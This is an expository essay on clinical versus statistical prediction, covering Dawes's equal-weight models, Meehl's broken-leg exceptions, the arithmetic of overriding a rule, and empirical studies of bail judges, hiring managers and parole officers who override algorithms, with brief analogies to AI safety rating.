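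An experiment with random weights changed his mind. Each predictor kept its direction, so a higher aptitude score always counted in a student's favor, but the size of its weight was random. A research assistant built 10,000 such models for each of several data sets. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan published the results in 1974. The table shows the average correlations with the outcome.

| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
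|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Oregon faculty's ratings of their students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

The random models did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better than both. The committee's .19 in the last row is the least reliable figure, because it rests on only 23 students, all of whom had been admitted. In *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, the philosophers Bishop and Trout go too far when they write that random models were as reliable as fitted ones, because regression did much better on the psychiatric task. They are right that the results undermine the flattering idea that experts follow a hidden policy. The judges knew whether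 each fact should raise or lower the prediction, but the weights they gave the facts were not worth preserving. Their models beat them by being consistent, and almost any sensible weights would have been good enough.

Weights matter so little because two sums that weight the same facts differently tend to rank people in nearly the same order. Suppose two standardized predictors, X and Y, are uncorrelated, and the best formula is 2X + Y. Someone who reverses the weights and uses X + 2Y still produces scores that correlate .80 with the best ones. Equal weights, X + Y, produce a correlation of .95. If the best formula correlates .50 with the outcome, the equal-weight formula therefore correlates about .47 with it. The loss is smaller when the predictors are positively correlated, as test scores and grades usually are. If X and Y correlate .5, the reversed formula correlates .93 with the best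 one, and the equal-weight formula .98. Statisticians call this a flat maximum because accuracy barely falls as the weights move away from their best values.

Getting a predictor's direction wrong reduces accuracy far more. If the best formula is X − Y and someone uses X + Y, the two sets of scores are uncorrelated when X and Y are uncorrelated. Equal weights also require predictors on a common scale, because adding a raw test score of 750 to a grade average of 3.3 would make the grades irrelevant. Each predictor should also keep its direction whatever the values of the others, which Dawes calls conditional monotonicity. For instance, a higher score on the schizophrenia scale makes psychosis more likely at any level of the other scales.

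That last condition may often fail in safety judgments. Precise instructions make an answer worse if the user wants to build a bomb and better if the user needs first aid. A formula that always counted precision as harmful would get the second case wrong, however carefully someone chose its weights. Separate rules for different kinds of request would fix this, provided the people writing them knew which kinds to separate.

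Where these conditions hold, equal weights can predict better than fitted ones. Dawes estimates that regression weights need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they do better on new cases. Regression did much better on the psychiatric data, which had 78 patients per scale, but equal weights did better on the Illinois data, which had only nine students per measure. The danger of overfitting is one reason such crude rules appear so often in this literature. Dawes reports one for marital happiness, the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments. In the first test, of 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 who called themselves happy did. A later test with 27 people found a more modest correlation of .40.

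Equal weights can also help when no outcome data exist. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, which they thought would more reliably stop an attacker. Opponents, including the American Civil Liberties Union, objected that the bullets caused worse injuries. Dawes describes how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should and shouldn't do, then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each should count, so the researchers weighted all three equally. The bullet with the best total was better at stopping an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury than the one in use, and the city council accepted it.

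Choosing the weights was easier than it sounds, because all but eight bullets were worse overall than some other bullet. Still, the ballistics experts no longer had to decide how much an injury mattered, and the politicians no longer had to guess what a bullet would do. A holistic safety rater has to predict effects and decide how much they matter at the same time. Dawes and Corrigan summarized the whole method as "Know what variables to look at and then know how to add", and choosing the variables still requires an expert.

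### Judging without feedback

Experience could teach people to combine facts better, but only if they found out how their cases ended. Many experts don't, or see only a skewed sample. A parole board may hear about released prisoners who commit new crimes, but it can't learn how the prisoners it didn't release would have behaved. In research on Pennsylvania parole described by Dawes and colleagues, interviewers' ratings correlated .27 with the seriousness of parolees' new offenses, while past heroin use alone correlated .45.

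A judgment can also help produce the outcome that seems to confirm it. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who expects a table to tip badly, serves it with less care, and gets a small tip. An admissions officer who picks a promising student may later take credit for a success that owes a lot to the teaching. Neither the waiter nor the officer learns what would have happened if they had judged differently.

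Memory makes this worse. Dawes notes that people easily recall a striking exception, such as someone with an unremarkable test score who earned a doctorate, and that one such story often persuades them more than statistics on many cases. He recommends that clinicians write down their predictions in advance and count the failures along with the successes. Safety raters could keep such records, but could rarely check their predictions because they almost never learn what a user did with an answer.

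Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease shows how skilled experts can be at observing, a part of the job that doesn't depend on feedback. Three pathologists recorded observations on 193 patients, all of whom later died, and rated the overall severity of each case. A formula using their observations predicted survival better than their own ratings did, and some of those ratings even tended to be higher for patients who lived longer. But the formula needed the pathologists' observations, which a layperson could not have supplied. Dawes compares such experts to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than lesser experts but know which ones to look at.

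The comparison is slightly unfair to the pathologists because they rated how severe the disease looked, while the researchers scored those ratings against how long the patients lived. The formula had an advantage because its weights were fitted to survival. A pathologist may have a sound idea of severity that doesn't track survival closely, although a severity rating would seem to be of little use if doctors could learn nothing from it about the course of a fatal disease. The study supports having experts record specific observations for a formula to combine. It is weaker evidence that pathologists would have failed if they had predicted survival times and received feedback on their predictions.

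### Recht's argument about scoring

Recht argues that even without any failing of this kind, the best method is bound to be statistical once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average score. He adapts a standard argument from decision theory that the mathematician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

Suppose there are *N* prisoners. Each has a record containing all the data available to the forecaster, and an outcome *y*, which is 1 if the prisoner violates parole and 0 otherwise. The forecaster makes a prediction *p* for each one. A scoring function *S*(*p*, *y*), fixed in advance, gives the cost of predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. The best forecaster is the one with the lowest average cost:

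average cost = (1/*N*) × the sum of *S*(*p*, *y*) over all the prisoners

Under the rules of the contest, prisoners with identical records must get identical predictions. We can therefore sort the prisoners into groups with the same record. Let *q* be the share of a group that violates parole. A fraction *q* of its members cost *S*(*p*, 1) each and the remaining 1 − *q* cost *S*(*p*, 0) each, so the group's average cost is

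*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

The overall average loss is the average of these group losses, weighted by group size. A prediction for one group doesn't affect the loss for any other, so we can minimize the overall average by minimizing each group's loss separately. Since the scoring function is fixed, the best prediction for each group depends only on its outcome rate, *q*.

The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, makes this concrete. It sets the cost at (*p* − *y*)², and the group's average cost then simplifies to

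(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term is the same whatever the forecast, and the first is zero when *p* equals *q*. Suppose 14 of the 20 men in a group violate parole, so *q* is .7. A forecast of .7 for every man has an average squared error of .21, and a forecast of .9 has one of .25. A judge who assigns .5 to a random half of the men and .9 to the rest also has an average squared error of .25, even though the forecasts average .7. The extra .04 is the penalty for inconsistency again, which here follows from the scoring.

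Changing how forecasts are scored changes which procedure is best. If the forecaster must answer yes or no and every mistake counts the same, the best answer is to predict a violation for all 20 men, which is wrong six times. Suppose instead that wrongly predicting a violation is five times as bad as missing one. Predicting violations for everyone then gives a penalty of 6 × 5 = 30, while predicting success for everyone gives 14. Predicting success is now the best answer, although nothing about the men has changed. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of metric already determines which procedure is best.

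### What the derivation proves

The mathematics is correct, but it is about the best possible predictions in hindsight, so it doesn't establish that any particular formula will beat any particular person. Nobody knows the outcome rates of future groups in advance, and with detailed records most groups are too small to estimate them. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow 2²¹ possible records, or about 2.1 million, and he had only 3,000 parolees, so he could not have looked up the rate for each record. He had to assume that favorable factors simply add up. The flat maximum, not the derivation, gives a reason why that should work.

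The derivation also doesn't rule out people winning in practice. A clinician with a good sense of the rates would score as well as a perfect table, and might beat a formula fitted to too little data. Clinicians usually fail to do so, but we know that from studying them, not from the derivation. Recht's claim that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition" therefore seems too strong. The definition implies only that nobody can beat the true rates using the recorded data alone.

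A defender of Meehl can add that the derivation assumes both sides have the same information, but in most of the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, the clinicians had more. They could notice differences between people whom the formula treated as identical. If an interviewer could tell which 14 of the 20 men would violate parole, the interviewer's error would be zero and the table's would be .21. The definitions therefore allowed clinicians to win those contests, but they rarely did.

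Bishop and Trout argue that almost any impression can be turned into a number, in response to the complaint that formulas win because experts can't use their richer, unquantified impressions. For example, a 1946 formula for predicting how long psychiatric patients would stay in the hospital used clinicians' own ratings of how well each patient understood his or her condition. Bishop and Trout also cite several studies in which gatekeepers such as admissions officers made worse predictions after an unstructured interview than from the file alone. That result is hard to explain if experts lose only because they lack rich information. Interviews seem to give people vivid impressions that they weigh too heavily.

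Some critics object to grouping people at all. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent doesn't have an 80% chance of doing so. He is certain either to reoffend or not, for reasons in his own life. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar objection in medicine ten years later. If every patient were truly unique, he wrote, doctors couldn't learn from their earlier patients. Hill's answer is persuasive against anyone who relies on clinical experience, because that experience is a memory of past cases. It doesn't apply to a clinician who reasons from causes, for instance by working out that a man's only accomplice has died. Meehl accepted that clinicians could do this, and insisted only that someone count how often they are right when they say a case is different.

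Critics of Dawes's work objected that correlation was the wrong measure, because refusing a qualified student and admitting a marginal one are not equally bad. Dawes replied that they hadn't named any loss function under which the judges would win. Recht's derivation strengthens his reply. Changing the loss function changes the best prediction for each group, but that prediction still depends on the group's outcome rate, so scoring predictions differently does not generally give intuition an advantage.

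Recht's more serious objection is to deciding individual cases by averages. A physician or trial judge may care about benefits that no one recorded as outcomes, and the people affected care more about their own case than about the average. This objection is weak if only accuracy matters, because a patient who knows nothing that separates her from others with the same record should want the method that is wrong less often. It is much stronger where people disagree about what should count as a good result. A parole table can minimize violations and still ignore the harm of keeping a harmless man in prison, if nobody included that harm in the score. AI developers make the same kind of choice when they decide what counts as a correct safety rating.

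The studies themselves may also put experts at a disadvantage. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), a notebook page by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, contrasts them with research on simple heuristics, which seems to show that people judge well under the conditions they normally face. Shalizi suggests that the experiments may not reproduce those conditions, that clinicians may not know which features guide their decisions, or that clinical judgment may be about as good as a brain can manage in a short time. He doesn't choose between these explanations. Only the first would make the contest unfair, and it fits poorly with cases such as admissions, where committees routinely decide from the same files that the formulas use.

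All of this assumes that the future resembles the past. If the share of violators in the group of 20 falls from .7 to .4, a table that still says .7 adds .09 to its Brier score. Recht warns that such changes happen often. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems to keep them accurate, while medical risk scores can stay unchanged for decades even though they may become ineffective within years. A clinician whose experience comes from the same past has the same problem, and may be slower to notice it than someone who checks a table against new results each month. But a clinician who knows why the old pattern held, and sees that the reason is gone, can adjust before any new results come in. This matters more for AI safety than for parole, because people who want harmful answers look for requests that existing rules don't catch.

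## What is a broken-leg case, and when does overriding the rule pay?

Meehl's 1954 book contains the standard example of someone rightly overriding an actuarial table. As Recht retells it, the table shows that a professor goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should lower that probability to near zero. In Grove and Meehl's version, he has a broken thigh bone and a hip cast, so he can't get to the theater on crutches.

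Everyone in this debate agrees that a forecaster should depart from the table in such a case. They disagree about how many real decisions are like it and whether people can recognize the ones that are.

### Why the table leaves out the leg

Someone could add broken legs to the table, but the table would then also need flu, a sick child, a snowstorm and a fire at the theater. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) call the range of such events infinite. An actuarial rule also needs past cases for each fact it uses, and a fact that occurs on one Friday in 10,000 may not appear in the data.

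Together, such facts can still matter a great deal. If each of 200 different facts had a 1-in-10,000 chance of turning up on a given Friday, about one Friday in 50 would have one. Grove and Meehl accept that many different rare facts could together cover a sizable group of patients for whom the formula is wrong. Adding a catch-all question, such as whether anything unusual would change the answer, would only bring back clinical judgment, because someone would have to use judgment to answer it.

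### How a broken leg differs from a hunch

Grove and Meehl argue that the example is persuasive because both the fact and its effect are nearly certain. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that people in hip casts don't go out to the movies, however much they like them. Predictions about behavior rarely have either certainty. A parole board member who is struck by a prisoner's remorse has to judge whether the remorse is real, and then whether remorse keeps people out of trouble.

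A little arithmetic shows why both are needed. Imagine that the professor has two good legs, but a colleague thinks he seemed depressed today. Say there is a 70% chance that the colleague is right, and that the professor goes to the movies on only half of Fridays when he is depressed and on 90% otherwise. The chance that he goes tonight is then

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62

A forecaster should lower the probability from 90% to 62% but should still say yes if the answer must be yes or no, even though the colleague is probably right and depression has a large effect.

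A special fact can also fail to set a case apart because other cases have it too. Dawes and colleagues describe a test of this at the University of Oregon, where the psychology department planned to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores were too low. Dawes told the admissions committee that he was screening these applicants out, but secretly passed on any who seemed to have a particular strength that the numbers missed. The committee didn't notice, and rated none of them high enough for a chance of admission. Every such applicant had a counterpart above the cutoff with a comparable strength.

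In the earlier example of children standing next to an unexploded firework, the rater has only one of the two near-certainties. If the children are there, a vague answer is plainly dangerous. But the rater knows about them only from the user, and someone who wants instructions for explosives could invent an emergency. The rater can avoid most of the problem here, because telling everyone to move away doesn't require explaining how to ignite anything.

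### Theory, costs and patterns

The 1989 article discusses three other ways a person might improve on a formula, one of which is to use a well-tested theory. An astronomer with such a theory can predict an eclipse in a town that has no record of one. The knowledge that a broken thigh bone can't bear weight is a simpler example. Theories about why people commit crimes or drop out of college are much less exact, so they give a person much weaker grounds for rejecting a formula's answer.

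A doctor can also be justified in overriding the formula when one kind of error does more harm than the other. If that imbalance is the same for every patient, the hospital can move the formula's cutoff instead. The doctor's discretion helps when the harms vary between patients in ways the formula leaves out, for instance if a scan is riskier than usual for a particular patient.

The last possibility is that experts recognize complex patterns that a weighted sum can't capture. Goldberg's judges showed a little of this skill, but in the wider research that Dawes and colleagues summarize, the part of people's judgments that a weighted sum couldn't explain was unrelated to accuracy.

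### The arithmetic of overriding

Take a rule that gives yes-or-no verdicts, and a judge who overrides it in a share *o* of cases. Override precision, *p*, is the share of those cases in which the rule was in fact wrong. These overrides each correct an error, and the rest each create one, so

change in accuracy = *o* × *p* − *o* × (1 − *p*) = *o*(2*p* − 1)

A judge who overrides 10% of cases with a precision of 70% adds 0.10 × 0.40, or four percentage points. With a precision of 40%, the same judge loses two points. The break-even precision is 50%, however accurate the rule is overall. (If there are more than two possible verdicts, as on a harm scale from 0 to 5, the judge may replace one wrong answer with another. The change is then *o* times the gap between the judge's accuracy and the rule's on the overridden cases.)

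If some errors are worse than others, let *B* be the harm that a correct override avoids and *H* the harm that a mistaken one does. By the same reasoning as for the blood-clot cutoff, overriding pays when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose that letting through a dangerous AI answer is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. A rater who blocks answers that the grader passed then breaks even if only 10% of those overrides are correct, while a rater who passes answers that the grader blocked needs 90% to be correct. So it could make sense to let the same person override the grader in one direction but not the other.

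When exceptions are rare, it is hard for even 50% of overrides to be correct. If a rule is wrong about 100 exceptions in 10,000 cases and right about the rest, its accuracy is 99%. Suppose a judge reviews every case and catches 90 of the exceptions, but also wrongly overrides the rule in 5% of the other 9,900 cases, adding 495 errors. With the ten missed exceptions, the total is 505, and accuracy falls to about 95%.

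The table shows what happens if the judge still catches 90 exceptions but overrides more or less freely in ordinary cases.

| Ordinary cases wrongly overridden | New errors | Override precision | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | about 50 | 65% | 99.4% |
| 0.9% | 90 | 50% | 99.0% |
| 2% | 198 | 31% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 495 | 15% | 95.0% |

The judge breaks even at 90 wrong overrides, a false-alarm rate of 90/9,900 or about 0.9%. Catching all 100 exceptions would raise this limit only to about 1%, so the judge has much more to gain by making fewer wrong overrides than by catching more exceptions. Ordinary cases are 99 times as common as exceptions, so to break even the judge must be at least 99 times as likely to override in an exception as in an ordinary case. The original judge overrides in 90% of exceptions and 5% of ordinary cases, which makes an override only 18 times as likely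 in an exception. That ratio would be impressive for a medical test, and it would be enough here if exceptions were more common.

The original judge's review prevents 90 missed exceptions but causes 495 mistaken overrides, so it is still worthwhile if a missed exception is more than 5.5 times as bad as a mistaken override.

A developer could also treat the judge's 585 overrides as requests for a second opinion. If a second judge had the same error rates and made mistakes independently of the first, both would override 81 exceptions and about 25 ordinary cases. Accuracy would rise to about 99.6%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since the same features of a case tend to mislead different people.

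### Counting the claimed exceptions

Meehl demanded that someone count how often clinicians are right about exceptions, which amounts to measuring their override precision. Nobody can tabulate the outcomes for every rare fact, but Meehl wrote, in a passage that Recht quotes, that once a clinician has made a definite guess, "we can check up on him actuarially".

People who don't count the results of their overrides are likely to overestimate how often overriding helps. Grove and Meehl complain that clinicians think about the cases in which overriding the formula would have prevented a mistake, and forget that the same policy would have caused mistakes in other cases.

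In his 1957 paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl thought that we mostly have to use our heads because nobody has a formula for the decision. If there is a formula and our heads disagree with it, he thought we should go with our heads when the situation is "as clear as a broken leg; otherwise, very, very seldom" (quoted in Bishop and Trout).

Grove and Meehl argue from existing comparisons that most claimed exceptions are false. Where the clinician and the rule agree, they are equally accurate, so any overall difference comes from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were right in most of those cases, they would be more accurate overall, which they rarely are. For example, the average judge in Goldberg's study was eight percentage points less accurate than the rule. Suppose that judge disagreed with the rule on 30% of the profiles (an invented figure)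 and was right in a fraction *p* of those disagreements. Then 0.30 × (2*p* − 1) = −0.08, so *p* is about 37%.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't settle whether clinicians can spot exceptions. In an exact tie the clinician is right in half of the disagreements, and nearly half of the 136 studies were close to ties. More importantly, as Grove and Meehl point out, a disagreement isn't always a claim that the case is exceptional. Clinicians who weight the facts poorly or inconsistently will often disagree with the rule without having noticed anything special, and these disagreements could hide a real ability to spot exceptions.

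For example, suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clinician judges 1,000 patients and disagrees with the formula about 200. In 20 of those cases the clinician has seen something like a broken leg, and is right about 18. The other 180 disagreements come from poor or inconsistent weighting, and the clinician is right about 72. In total the clinician is right about 90 and wrong about 110, and so does worse than the formula by 20 patients. If a manager forbade only the 20 special overrides, that gap would grow to 36 patients. If the clinician instead followed the formula everywhere except in those 20 cases, the clinician would do better than the formula by 16 patients.

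Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that, if research confirmed this pattern, clinicians should learn to accept that the formula is generally better and override it only for clear exceptions. In 1996 they knew of no study that had addressed the question.

### Bishop and Trout's case against departing from a rule

Bishop and Trout start by arguing that if a rule is more reliable than an expert and the two disagree, the rule is more likely to be right. This is true of all yes-or-no disagreements between the rule and the expert taken together, but it needn't be true of the few that the expert would pick out as exceptional, such as the 20 patients above. The argument therefore works against experts who override the rule whenever they disagree with it, but is much weaker against those who override it only in cases they consider exceptional.

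Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, cite studies in which experts who could override a rule found too many exceptions and predicted less accurately than the rule alone. They conclude that overriding is wise only in very unusual circumstances.

In their later book, Bishop and Trout add the explanation that people invent causes too easily. Psychologists once blamed autism on mothers who rejected their children, because parents of autistic children could remember times when they had not been accepting, as most parents presumably could. Bishop and Trout argue that a story like this makes people feel they understand, and that they then think they know when a rule doesn't apply. This is a good reason to require that the cause behind an override be as well established as the effect of a hip cast.

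Bishop and Trout apply the same caution to unfamiliar settings. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a score based on 12 facts about an offender, came from research on violent psychiatric patients in Canada and later worked for other groups, including criminals in the United States. As far as they knew, nobody had tried it in India. They would still use it there if there were no time to test it. The guide might well be less accurate in India, but unaided judgment has done worse in similar situations and may be no better suited to the new one. When the stakes are high and a test is possible, they recommend testing the rule against experts first.

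This is persuasive if the only objection to the rule is that the setting is new, but less so if people are trying to defeat the rule. A safety policy's good record on ordinary requests is weak evidence that it will catch a dangerous request that someone keeps rewording to get past it. Human raters might not do any better, since the same wording could fool them.

Bishop and Trout do allow some overrides. A colleague of theirs, who developed a rule for predicting whether people convicted of child sexual abuse would reoffend, admitted that the rule should always be corrected if it gives a dead person any chance of reoffending. They also think that experts can sometimes improve on a "grounded" rule, meaning one whose success we can explain. Their example is a rule for judging how far prostate cancer has spread, which uses the patient's age, a blood test, a pathologist's grading of tissue samples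 and a scan. Doctors understand why all of these except age help, so they have some basis for recognizing a patient in whom one of them is misleading. The rule that predicts marital happiness from how often a couple makes love minus how often they argue is not grounded, because nobody has a comparable theory of why it works.

People who write a safety policy usually know why they included each rule, so a rater can see when the reason doesn't apply, such as when precise instructions would help someone give first aid. But knowing a rule's purpose isn't evidence that following the rule reduces harm, and the doctors have evidence as well as an explanation.

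The case against overriding the rule is weakest when the expert has information that the rule doesn't include. Dawes and colleagues cite a 1990 study of business forecasting by Blattberg and Hoch, who found that managers had information that their models lacked and recommended "50% model and 50% manager". With this kind of averaging, nobody has to decide which cases are exceptional. It can't be used for a yes-or-no verdict unless the expert and the rule both give probabilities first.

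Bishop and Trout reply that an expert's advantage is usually temporary, because someone can add the expert's knowledge to the rule. That seems to have happened in critical care, where a specialist had beaten the scoring system APACHE-II. Dawes and colleagues note that its successor, APACHE-III, predicted survival to hospital discharge better than judgments like the specialist's did. Recht adds that computers can use far more kinds of information than in Meehl's day, because language models can now process detailed patient records.

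However, revising a rule works best for facts that recur. After one professor breaks a leg, the sociologist can add broken legs to the actuarial table, but the next Friday a burst pipe that isn't in the table may keep a professor home. A language model that reads about the pipe may well draw the right conclusion, but it is then using something like the clinician's judgment, so Meehl's demand for a count applies to it too.

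## What happens when people are free to override a rule?

Meehl advised people to override a formula only when the exception was as clear as a broken leg. In most settings researchers have studied, people override much more often than that and get worse results than the rule alone would have. But a few people do better than the rule, and staff at one child-welfare office seem to have limited the damage when the rule broke down.

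### Early experiments

Goldberg and Leonard Rorer ran an early experiment in which judges saw a rule's answer before giving their own. Every judge would have done better by always following the rule.

Leli and Filskov (1984), in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, compared judgments made with and without the rule's answer. Five experienced clinical psychologists and five interns used intelligence test results to judge which of 24 people had brain damage. Half of them did. The rule used only two facts: whether the person's IQ was above or below what their education would suggest, and whether it was above or below what their occupation would suggest. The psychologists and interns had both facts and the scores on each part of the test.

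The rule classified 83% of the people correctly. The interns classified 63% correctly without it, and the psychologists 58%. Both groups then judged the same 24 people again with the rule's answer printed on each sheet. The interns improved to 67% (Dawes and colleagues give 68%) and the psychologists to 75%. Both groups would have scored higher if they had always copied the rule's answer.

But the scoring made both groups look less accurate than their members were. Leli and Filskov counted a group as right about a person only if at least four of its five members were right. If five people are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, at least four of them will be right in only about 74% of cases. After seeing the rule's results, two of the psychologists individually matched its 20 correct answers, and a third got 21. The gap between 75% and 83% is also just two people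 out of 24, which could easily be chance. The experiment shows that experienced clinicians can gain a lot from a good rule, but it is too small to show whether any of them can improve on it.

### Comparing a bail judge with an algorithm

Much better evidence comes from a court that has used an algorithm for years. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. These judges decide whether a defendant goes free or stays in jail until trial. By law, they may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The researchers call either outcome misconduct, and count a new arrest as a new crime.

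The algorithm is a simple points system based on facts such as the defendant's age and previous convictions. It recommends detention for the riskiest 16% of defendants. The judge sees the recommendation in a short report, which also includes facts the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes. They overrode the algorithm in 18% of 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. They released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

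As with the doctors who looked for lung clots, a simple comparison of misconduct rates would not separate skill from strictness. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, the algorithm releases the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If 14 of the judge's 80 and 11 of the algorithm's 80 commit misconduct, the rates are 17.5% and about 13.8%, and the difference must come from whom each released. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but ranks defendants in the same order would tie with it, because both would release the same people at that rate.

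But the judge had detained some of the algorithm's 80 defendants, so nobody can observe whether they would have missed a court date. If the researchers had assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%.

They got around this by using the way the court assigns cases. A defendant gets whichever judge is on duty, so judges who work the same kinds of shifts see similar people, almost as if the court had drawn lots. The researchers could then estimate the missing outcomes in three steps:

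1. Take all defendants whose risk scores fall below some cutoff, and find out what share of them each judge released and how many of those released committed misconduct.
2. Plot the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, and fit a straight line through the points.
3. Read off the line's value at a release rate of 100%. This is the estimated misconduct rate if the court released everyone below the cutoff, as the algorithm would.

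Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so the line doesn't have to extend far beyond the data for low cutoffs. Repeating the steps for different cutoffs gives the misconduct rate expected under the algorithm at each release rate. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8% for the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7% for all defendants.

### How the judges did

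On average, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rates. This is an increase of about 15%, or roughly 300 extra offenses a year. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of defendants at random. In the journal version, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025, *Review of Economic Studies*) report the same 90% and 10% figures and describe most judges' overrides as no better than random.

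The comparison with a lottery is the most striking result, but also the least certain. A lottery would release people of average risk, so about 14.7% of them would commit misconduct. Among the defendants the judges released, the rate was 15.9%. The judges released 83% of defendants, so for the overall rate to be 14.7%, the other 17% would have had a rate of only about 9%. The judges therefore seem to have jailed people who were safer than those they released. But the 14.7% is an estimate with a standard error of one percentage point. If the true figure were 15.7%, the detained defendants would have had a rate of almost 15%, close to that of the people released, and the judges as a group would have done about as well as a lottery. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is more certain. The standard error for that share of judges is about 6 percentage points, compared with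 14 for the share who did worse than a lottery.

On these figures, releasing everyone would lower the misconduct *rate* among released defendants, but because more people would be released, the number of defendants committing misconduct would rise from about 13 to 15 per 100 arrested.

Judges may also have goals that the misconduct rate doesn't capture, such as preventing violence much more than missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by how much it harms society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial gaps in their release decisions, so the judges weren't giving up accuracy for racial fairness. When the researchers replaced the points system with a better rule, a modern machine-learning model, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm rose to 95%.

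### What set the better judges apart

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, so the better judges weren't just lucky. To find out why they did better, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained those with at least a 90% probability of being worse than the algorithm, and the stronger group contained everyone else. Some judges in the stronger group probably did no better than the algorithm, but the group's decisions overall led to 1.5 percentage points less misconduct than the algorithm's would have. The weaker group's decisions led to 3.5 points more.

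The stronger judges overrode at about the same rate as the weaker ones, at similar risk scores, and for defendants with similar records. Police work was the only background that predicted which group a judge belonged to, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the stronger judges. Years of experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict it.

The two groups did differ in how they used facts that the algorithm ignored. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or who lived in another state, although each fact only weakly predicts misconduct. They gave too little weight to more informative facts, such as a violent charge or a warning from court staff that the defendant might harm someone. In a survey about how they set bail, the weaker judges put much more importance on demographic factors such as race, while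 the stronger judges put more on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

Goldberg found that a model of a judge's decisions usually predicted better than the judge did. This was true of the weaker bail judges, but the stronger ones did better than models of their decisions that used only the same facts as the algorithm, presumably because they also made good use of other facts.

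Weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. Judges occasionally heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as murder or rape, while free before trial. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case provided almost no information about later defendants. Still, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the following four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed.

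Some of the stronger judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from better prediction. They were 9 percentage points more likely to order conditions related to drugs or alcohol, and 13 points more likely to order supervision before trial. The weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, a judge who orders them will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at choosing whom to release.

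### Hiring and parole

Employers also have to tell well-founded overrides from mistakes. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. Managers who did this more often hired people who left the job sooner, even compared with managers who had similar applicants. If they had made these exceptions because they noticed something valuable in interviews, their workers should have been at least as good as other managers'.

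Doctors who depart from guidelines can have the same difficulty. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others on the treatment of atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat. It found that measurable differences between patients didn't justify most of the doctors' departures from the guidelines, and that many doctors chose no better than at random.

The evidence on people already convicted is more mixed. In *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (2018), Jean-Pierre Guay and Geneviève Parent examined a widely used risk score that lets staff change an offender's risk level. The changed levels predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

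Parole officers in Georgia seem at first to have done better. Each parolee's risk score, from 1 to 10, sets a recommended level of supervision (standard, high or specialized), which the officer can override. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines 8,352 parolees whose scores were next to a boundary between levels. Officers overrode the recommendation for about a quarter of them. Parolees supervised more strictly than recommended were 5 to 8 percentage points less likely to be arrested within three years than those whose officers followed the score, depending on which other facts the researchers adjusted for. Looser supervision than recommended made no significant difference.

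The lower arrest rate doesn't show that the officers predicted better than the score. Closer supervision may prevent crime no matter who receives it, in which case the officers would have produced the same benefit by picking parolees at random. The two groups also differed from the start, because the officers chose whom to supervise more closely. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked riskier people, which would mean the true benefit was larger than it looked. These parolees did have more arrests for violence, but they were also slightly older and had fewer felony arrests overall (5.1 on average, compared with 5.6), which would normally suggest a lower risk. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they couldn't adjust for whatever else an officer noticed.

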